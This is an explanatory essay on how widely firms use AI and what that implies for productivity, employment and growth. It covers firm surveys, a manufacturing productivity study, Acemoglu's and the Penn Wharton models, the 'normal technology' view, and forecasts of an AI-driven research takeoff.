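Many firms seem to use AI already, but not yet intensively. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms used AI, but the executives themselves used it for an average of only 1.5 hours a week, and nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's productivity over the previous three years.

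The productivity J-curve is one explanation. Suppose a firm of 100 workers moves five from production to retraining staff and redesigning its processes around AI. Output falls by about 5% while the wage bill stays the same, so measured productivity drops. If the redesign works, output later rises above its old level with the same workforce. A firm that only buys the software avoids the drop but may also miss most of the gain.

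The most detailed test for AI is *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025). Zolas did not write it, but three of its four authors worked with him on the 2017 data. The researchers used two datasets. One combines the 2021 plant survey with data on each plant's output, workforce and management. The other takes AI use from Zolas's survey and follows about 55,000 manufacturing firms from 2012 to 2017, so the researchers could compare each firm with its own past. In 2021, 23% of plants used any AI, but AI use was only about 8% by the researchers' measure of intensity.

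Plants that used more AI were less productive at first. An increase of one standard deviation in the study's index of AI use was associated with 1.33% lower productivity, after adjustments for size, age, other technology and many more factors. AI-using plants also had more half-finished goods waiting between steps, invested more in robots and cut staff. These changes suggest that AI disrupted production, and that the lower productivity wasn't only a result of failing to measure investment in new processes.

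The study also reports a much larger figure, a productivity loss of about 44%, which should be read with caution. Plants that expect to gain from AI tend to adopt it first, and this can hide losses in a simple comparison of adopters and non-adopters. The researchers therefore used the fact that some plants named a shortage of AI skills as a barrier. If the shortage affects productivity only by making AI use less likely, they can use it to estimate AI's effect on plants whose decision to adopt depends on having those skills.

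The researchers say the 44% applies only to such plants and not to digitally advanced ones that would have adopted anyway. It may be too high even for the marginal plants. A plant that has studied AI closely enough to notice a skills gap may be better run in ways the data miss, and the method would then wrongly count the others' poorer results as an effect of AI. The direction of the effect is more believable than its size, which McElheran and colleagues put at around 60 percentage points in an April 2025 version and at 44% in December.

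The later gains are smaller but cover several years. Among young plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% higher growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021. Among firms of all ages, it was associated with 0.8% growth in employment over four years in which employment across manufacturing fell by 1.5%. These figures include only businesses that survived, so they overstate the average result if AI helped cause others to close. The researchers could not say how long the dip lasted because they did not know when each plant had started using AI. The study covers AI from before ChatGPT, much of it built into physical production, where mistakes are costly. An office that uses a chatbot to draft letters may have no dip.

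### Reasons to expect faster or slower spread

Generative AI was much easier to start using than the PC. Bick and his coauthors point out that early computer users had to buy expensive hardware and early internet users needed a modem and a service contract, while ChatGPT was free or cheap and required no technical skill. Zolas's work on the hierarchy of technologies showed that most firms also had digital records and cloud services already. These advantages help explain why first use has spread so quickly, but they do less to deepen use.

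Software updates could also deepen use. A firm that bought an AI writing tool in 2024 may find two years later that the same subscription can also analyze its accounts or write its software. The product improves without another purchase, whereas a factory owner with a sound multi-story building had good reason to keep it until it wore out, even after unit drive had made it obsolete. This difference is the best reason to think that the long delay between installing electric motors and redesigning factories will not recur with AI.

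The firm still has to let the tool do the work. A general chatbot doesn't come with access to the firm's records, and connecting it takes staff time and raises privacy questions. A clinic or an accounting firm remains liable for the AI's mistakes, so it may keep paying someone to check every result. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* criticizes much of the research on AI and jobs for covering only whether AI can technically do a task, not whether using it would be worth the cost. In the 2021 plant survey, manufacturers named cost and the lack of a suitable use among the barriers.

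Reorganization is probably the slowest part, especially for established businesses. In the manufacturing study, older plants accounted for much of the productivity loss, and about half of their loss was associated with abandoning useful management routines, such as tracking production targets. Young plants had fewer such routines to lose. If offices are similar, deep use of AI may depend partly on how quickly new firms displace old ones, which an adoption rate does not measure.

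## What adoption rates say about growth and takeoff

A forecast of AI's impact may cover what AI systems can do, how widely people use them, or how much they change output and employment. The Census surveys measure use, which can change little while the best AI systems improve enormously. AI scores on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, rose from 40% at the end of 2025 to 94% by September 2026 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). About a quarter of American firms were using AI by then, and few of the others were holding off because AI wasn't good enough at mathematics.

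A low adoption rate sets a rough limit on how much AI can affect output now, because firms that don't use AI gain from it only indirectly, for example through cheaper supplies. But the rate doesn't measure how much the firms that use AI gain, and most of the disagreement among economists is about the size of that gain.

### Acemoglu's calculation

The best-known low estimate comes from one of Zolas's coauthors, the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), he calculated AI's effect over ten years on total factor productivity, which is output relative to the labor and capital that produce it:

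productivity gain = share of the economy affected × average cost saving

In Acemoglu's estimate, $4.60 of every $100 an economy spends on production pays for tasks that AI makes 14.4% cheaper. That saves about $0.66, which can pay for 0.66% more output. The $4.60 comes from multiplying the share of work he took to be exposed to AI, about 20%, by the share of that work he assumed would be worth automating, 23%, a figure from a study of computer vision. The 14.4% is lower than the labor savings of about 27% suggested by early experiments with generative AI, because labor is only a little over half the cost of the affected tasks. These gains add less than 0.07 percentage points to growth a year. Acemoglu thought even this was probably too high, because the experiments had tested AI on fairly easy tasks.

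Acemoglu's formula does not include an adoption rate. His paper mentions the Census research, with a figure of under 1.5% of firms investing in AI, only as background. Using an adoption rate as the affected share would be a mistake, because it would count everything a firm produces as affected even if one employee used a chatbot only to draft emails. Replacing 4.6% with 25% in this way would give a gain of 3.6%.

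### Adding an adoption path

The speed of adoption affects when AI's economic gains arrive. A 5% gain in output adds about 0.5 percentage points a year to growth if it arrives over 10 years, but only 0.12 points a year if it takes 40. The economy ends up equally large in both cases, but only the faster gain would be easy to see in national statistics.

The Penn Wharton Budget Model, a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, added this timing to Acemoglu's formula in 2025. Arnon's *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth* multiplies the long-run gain by the share of profitable AI uses that businesses would have adopted by each date. It also changes some of Acemoglu's inputs.

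| | Acemoglu | Arnon |
|---|---|---|
| Work exposed to AI | 20% | 40% |
| Share of the economy affected | 4.6% | Just under 10%, rising to about 15% |
| Saving in labor costs | 27% | 25%, rising to 40% |
| Productivity gain | 0.66% in ten years | 1.5% by 2035, 3.7% by 2075 |

Arnon's exposed share is double Acemoglu's, mainly because Acemoglu counted only tasks where AI could do at least 90% of the work, while Arnon also counted those where it could do 50% to 90%. Both used the same task ratings, so much of the difference between their forecasts comes from how they chose to read one rating scale.

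Arnon built the adoption path by combining the histories of the PC, the internet, the smartphone and cloud computing. At work, each reached 40% to 50% of workers by the end of its first decade and then spread more slowly. On this path AI adds 0.01 percentage points to productivity growth in 2025, 0.09 in 2027 and about 0.2 at the peak in 2032. The boost then fades as businesses run out of profitable new uses. The cloud computing history is an employment-weighted rate from the ABS, but Arnon does not use the Census figures on AI.

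Arnon's adoption path could be too fast or too slow. The older curves mostly count people or firms with any use, whereas the formula requires the share of profitable tasks that AI has taken on. If that share grows more slowly than the number of users, as happened with electric motors, the gains will come later than Arnon projects. But 41% of workers used generative AI three years after ChatGPT's release, well ahead of his historical pattern.

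The assumptions about AI itself matter more for the long run. If labor is about 60% of the cost of the affected tasks, Arnon's starting values give a long-run gain of about 1.4% (9.2% × 25% × 60%), and his later values give about 3.6%. More than half of the eventual gain therefore comes from assuming that AI will improve and that the industries exposed to it will grow. His evidence on savings comes from tools such as ChatGPT-3.5 and early GitHub Copilot, which are far out of date. He also leaves out new products and any effect of AI on innovation, so the model cannot produce a takeoff in which AI speeds up research.

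### The case for a slow transformation

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI's economic effects will unfold over decades. They distinguish between inventing new methods, such as large language models, building useful products, and getting people and organizations to adopt them. Each stage can only move so fast. A model may pass the bar exam, but Narayanan points out in slides of the same title that answering exam questions is not a lawyer's job. The product still has to be reliable on real cases, and the law firm has to change how it works.

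Narayanan relies on surveys of workers rather than Census counts of firms. He estimates that workers use generative AI for only 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours and that this raises labor productivity by 0.125% to 0.875%, consistent with a 25% time saving on those hours. Acemoglu's method is similar but uses the affected share of the economy instead of the share of hours worked.

Rapid progress in AI does not by itself refute this view. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) warned that readers who accepted their thesis because GPT-5 disappointed them might have misunderstood it. But after 2026, one part does look weaker: Narayanan's argument that adoption limits innovation because AI must now learn from use in the world. The argument fits his example of self-driving cars, where mistakes kill people and the evidence comes from roads. It applies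 much less well to mathematics and programming, because a computer can check many of the answers and a laboratory can train on them without waiting for customers.

The economist Tyler Cowen reached a similar conclusion for different reasons, guessing in 2025 that AI would add about half a percentage point a year to growth. He argues that the parts of the economy that AI improves least, such as much of government and health care, will take up a growing share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. The remaining human and institutional delays matter more as AI becomes more capable. Half a point a year is still more than twice the peak effect Arnon projects, and over 30 years it would make the economy 16% larger than it would otherwise be.

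In 2026 Stanford economist Charles Jones emphasized the tasks that hold back the rest. Suppose a product takes 100 hours of work spread over many tasks, all of them necessary. If AI does 20 of the hours for free, each unit needs only 80 hours of work, so the same workers can make 25% more. Automating 50 hours doubles output, automating 90 raises it tenfold, and automating 99 raises it a hundredfold. Most of the gain comes from the last few tasks, so growth could stay modest through a long period of impressive automation.

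This arithmetic also means that small effects so far are limited evidence against large ones later. An economy on its way to a hundredfold gain would show only modest gains at 20% automation. Whether growth ever accelerates depends on whether there are necessary tasks that AI remains unable to do, which a survey of current users can't show.

Cowen's and Jones's arguments don't depend on Census data, but policymakers have been hearing a similar conclusion. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists described AI use to Kevin Warsh of the Federal Reserve as "wide but shallow".

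### Effects reported so far

Firms that use AI report few effects on employment. The first detailed AI questions in the BTOS, in 2023–24, covered whether AI was doing tasks that employees had done before and whether it had changed the number of employees. Bonney and her coauthors found that firms often used AI in place of workers on particular tasks, but that few had reduced employment because of it. Both can be true because a bookkeeper who no longer types up invoices may spend the time chasing late payments. An employer that needs fewer workers may also choose not to replace people who leave, and a manager might not think of that as a reduction caused by AI.

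Most of the executives surveyed by Yotzov and colleagues had seen no effect on productivity, and more than 90% reported no effect on employment over the previous three years. A productivity gain of 1% over three years would be hard to notice in most companies, because their sales move by much more than that for other reasons. The "no effect" answers therefore probably include some small effects.

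They expected much larger effects over the next three years. On average, they predicted that AI would raise productivity by 1.4% and output by 0.8%, and cut employment by 0.7%. About half of the productivity gain would therefore come from employing fewer people. The full gain would add to national output only if those people found equally productive work elsewhere. American executives expected a productivity gain of 2.25%, or roughly 0.75 points a year, about eight times what Arnon projects for 2027. American employees, asked the same questions, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

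Hardly any of the predicted productivity gain depends on new adopters. Some 69% of firms already used AI, and 75% of executives expected their firms to be using it within three years. If they are right, productivity effects will grow from almost nothing to something visible while the adoption rate rises by only six points, so a forecaster who tracks only adoption would miss most of the change.

These are still only expectations. Firms have predicted their own adoption of AI fairly well but have been much worse at predicting how they would use it, and a productivity forecast depends on how they use it.

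### Takeoff through automated research

A takeoff in capabilities requires very few adopters. If AI can do the work of AI researchers, a handful of laboratories could use it to build better AI, which would then do the research faster. This loop does not depend on ordinary businesses, such as construction companies or dental practices, adopting AI.

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group known for its scenario *AI 2027*, forecasts in its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) that a "superhuman AI researcher" will likely arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. This milestone is roughly the point at which a company would rather lose all its human researchers than its AI ones, even if the humans were the best in the world. The group also gives a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

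Lifland and his coauthors rely mainly on an estimate by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, that Anthropic is making progress about twice as fast as it has historically, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. They convert this into an AI-driven speed-up of 1.7 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was under 4% in even their most aggressive model. They then extend several trends, including employees' own reports of how much AI helps them and the share of research tasks that Anthropic has automated. Most of these methods point to 2027, and the slowest to mid-2028.

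The forecast is serious, but it relies heavily on a single estimate for one company. METR would not be surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. At 1.3 times, the same 80% share would imply an AI-driven speed-up of only about 1.2 times. Agreement between the methods is also weaker support than it looks, because several of them extrapolate from the same few months of unusually fast progress.

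No plausible BTOS result would change this forecast much. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) added two ways of predicting when AI would automate coding, one based on how much AI speeds up engineers at AI companies and the other on AI revenue. Only revenue has much to do with ordinary customers, who matter to a research takeoff mainly because they help pay for the computers it would run on.

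### Spending and intensity

Revenue also reflects how much each firm spends on AI, which the adoption rate does not. A bank that spends $50 million on AI and a florist with one chatbot account each count as one adopter. Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, scored 18 months of predictions and found that most had been too low. Superforecasters, people with strong records of predicting world events, expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined $90 billion in annualized revenue by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, they had reached $100 billion by July. Even *AI 2027* put the largest AI company's revenue at $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning around $65 billion.

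AI use at work also exceeded predictions. Most forecasters expected AI to assist with 4% of work tasks by the end of 2025, and the actual figure was 5.7%. But Todd notes that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right about that.

Those results are consistent with each other, because spending can grow very fast for several years before its effect on GDP is large enough to distinguish from other influences. Revenue of $100 billion is less than 0.1% of world output. Customers presumably get more from AI than they pay for it, but even if they got five times as much, the total would be under 0.5%. If AI saved a quarter of the time on 5.7% of tasks, workers would gain about 1.4% of their time, and they would spend some of that on longer breaks or more careful work.

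### Is slow diffusion an excuse?

Dwarkesh Patel, who interviews AI researchers on his podcast, argued in December 2025 that people use slow diffusion to excuse what the models still cannot do. If AI systems were like skilled employees on a server, he reasoned, firms would take them on faster than they hire people, because such a system could read a company's documents in minutes and copies of it could share what one had learned. Businesses could fund a true substitute from the enormous sums they already spend on wages.

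Patel takes low adoption as evidence that AI cannot yet learn a job and do all of it reliably. The 2019 ABS gives this view some support, since half of non-users said AI did not apply to their business and few complained about its price. If Patel is right, S-curves are also a bad guide to future adoption. An AI that could join a firm as a new employee does would need much less of the reorganization that slowed the spread of electricity, so adoption could jump as soon as it went on sale.

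In a February 2026 interview with Patel, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took a position between the two camps. He said that diffusion takes time even for products that plainly work, because large companies must complete legal, security and purchasing reviews and persuade their own staff. He still expected AI to spread much faster than any earlier technology, and cited Anthropic's revenue, which had been growing about tenfold a year. Amodei has an obvious interest in that forecast, though revenue since then has supported his view more than those of most outsiders.

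Patel is probably right that capability has been the main limit on adoption for most small firms. His comparison with hiring works less well for a hospital or a bank. A hospital can check a nurse's license and references, but it has no established way to vet an AI doing the same job, however capable the AI is.

### From faster research to higher output

Even if AI fully automated research, the effect would take time to show up in GDP. Suppose a new drug needs four years of laboratory work and eight years of trials and approval. AI that makes the laboratory work ten times faster cuts the total by 30%, from 12 years to 8.4. A better battery needs a factory with permits and a grid connection, and then customers who want to buy it. Software has far fewer such steps, so its output could respond within months, but software is a small part of the economy.

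These delays limit growth less in the long run than at first. A drug trial may take eight years even if the research behind it is excellent, but a country with enough patients, staff and money can run a hundred trials at once. Research that produced ten times as many good drug candidates could therefore raise output a great deal after a lag of several years. AI might also shorten the later stages by designing smaller trials or running construction robots. Amodei described roughly this pattern for biology in his 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He expected powerful AI to compress 50 to 100 years of progress into 5 to 10, and gave slow experiments and clinical trials as a reason it could not happen in one or two.
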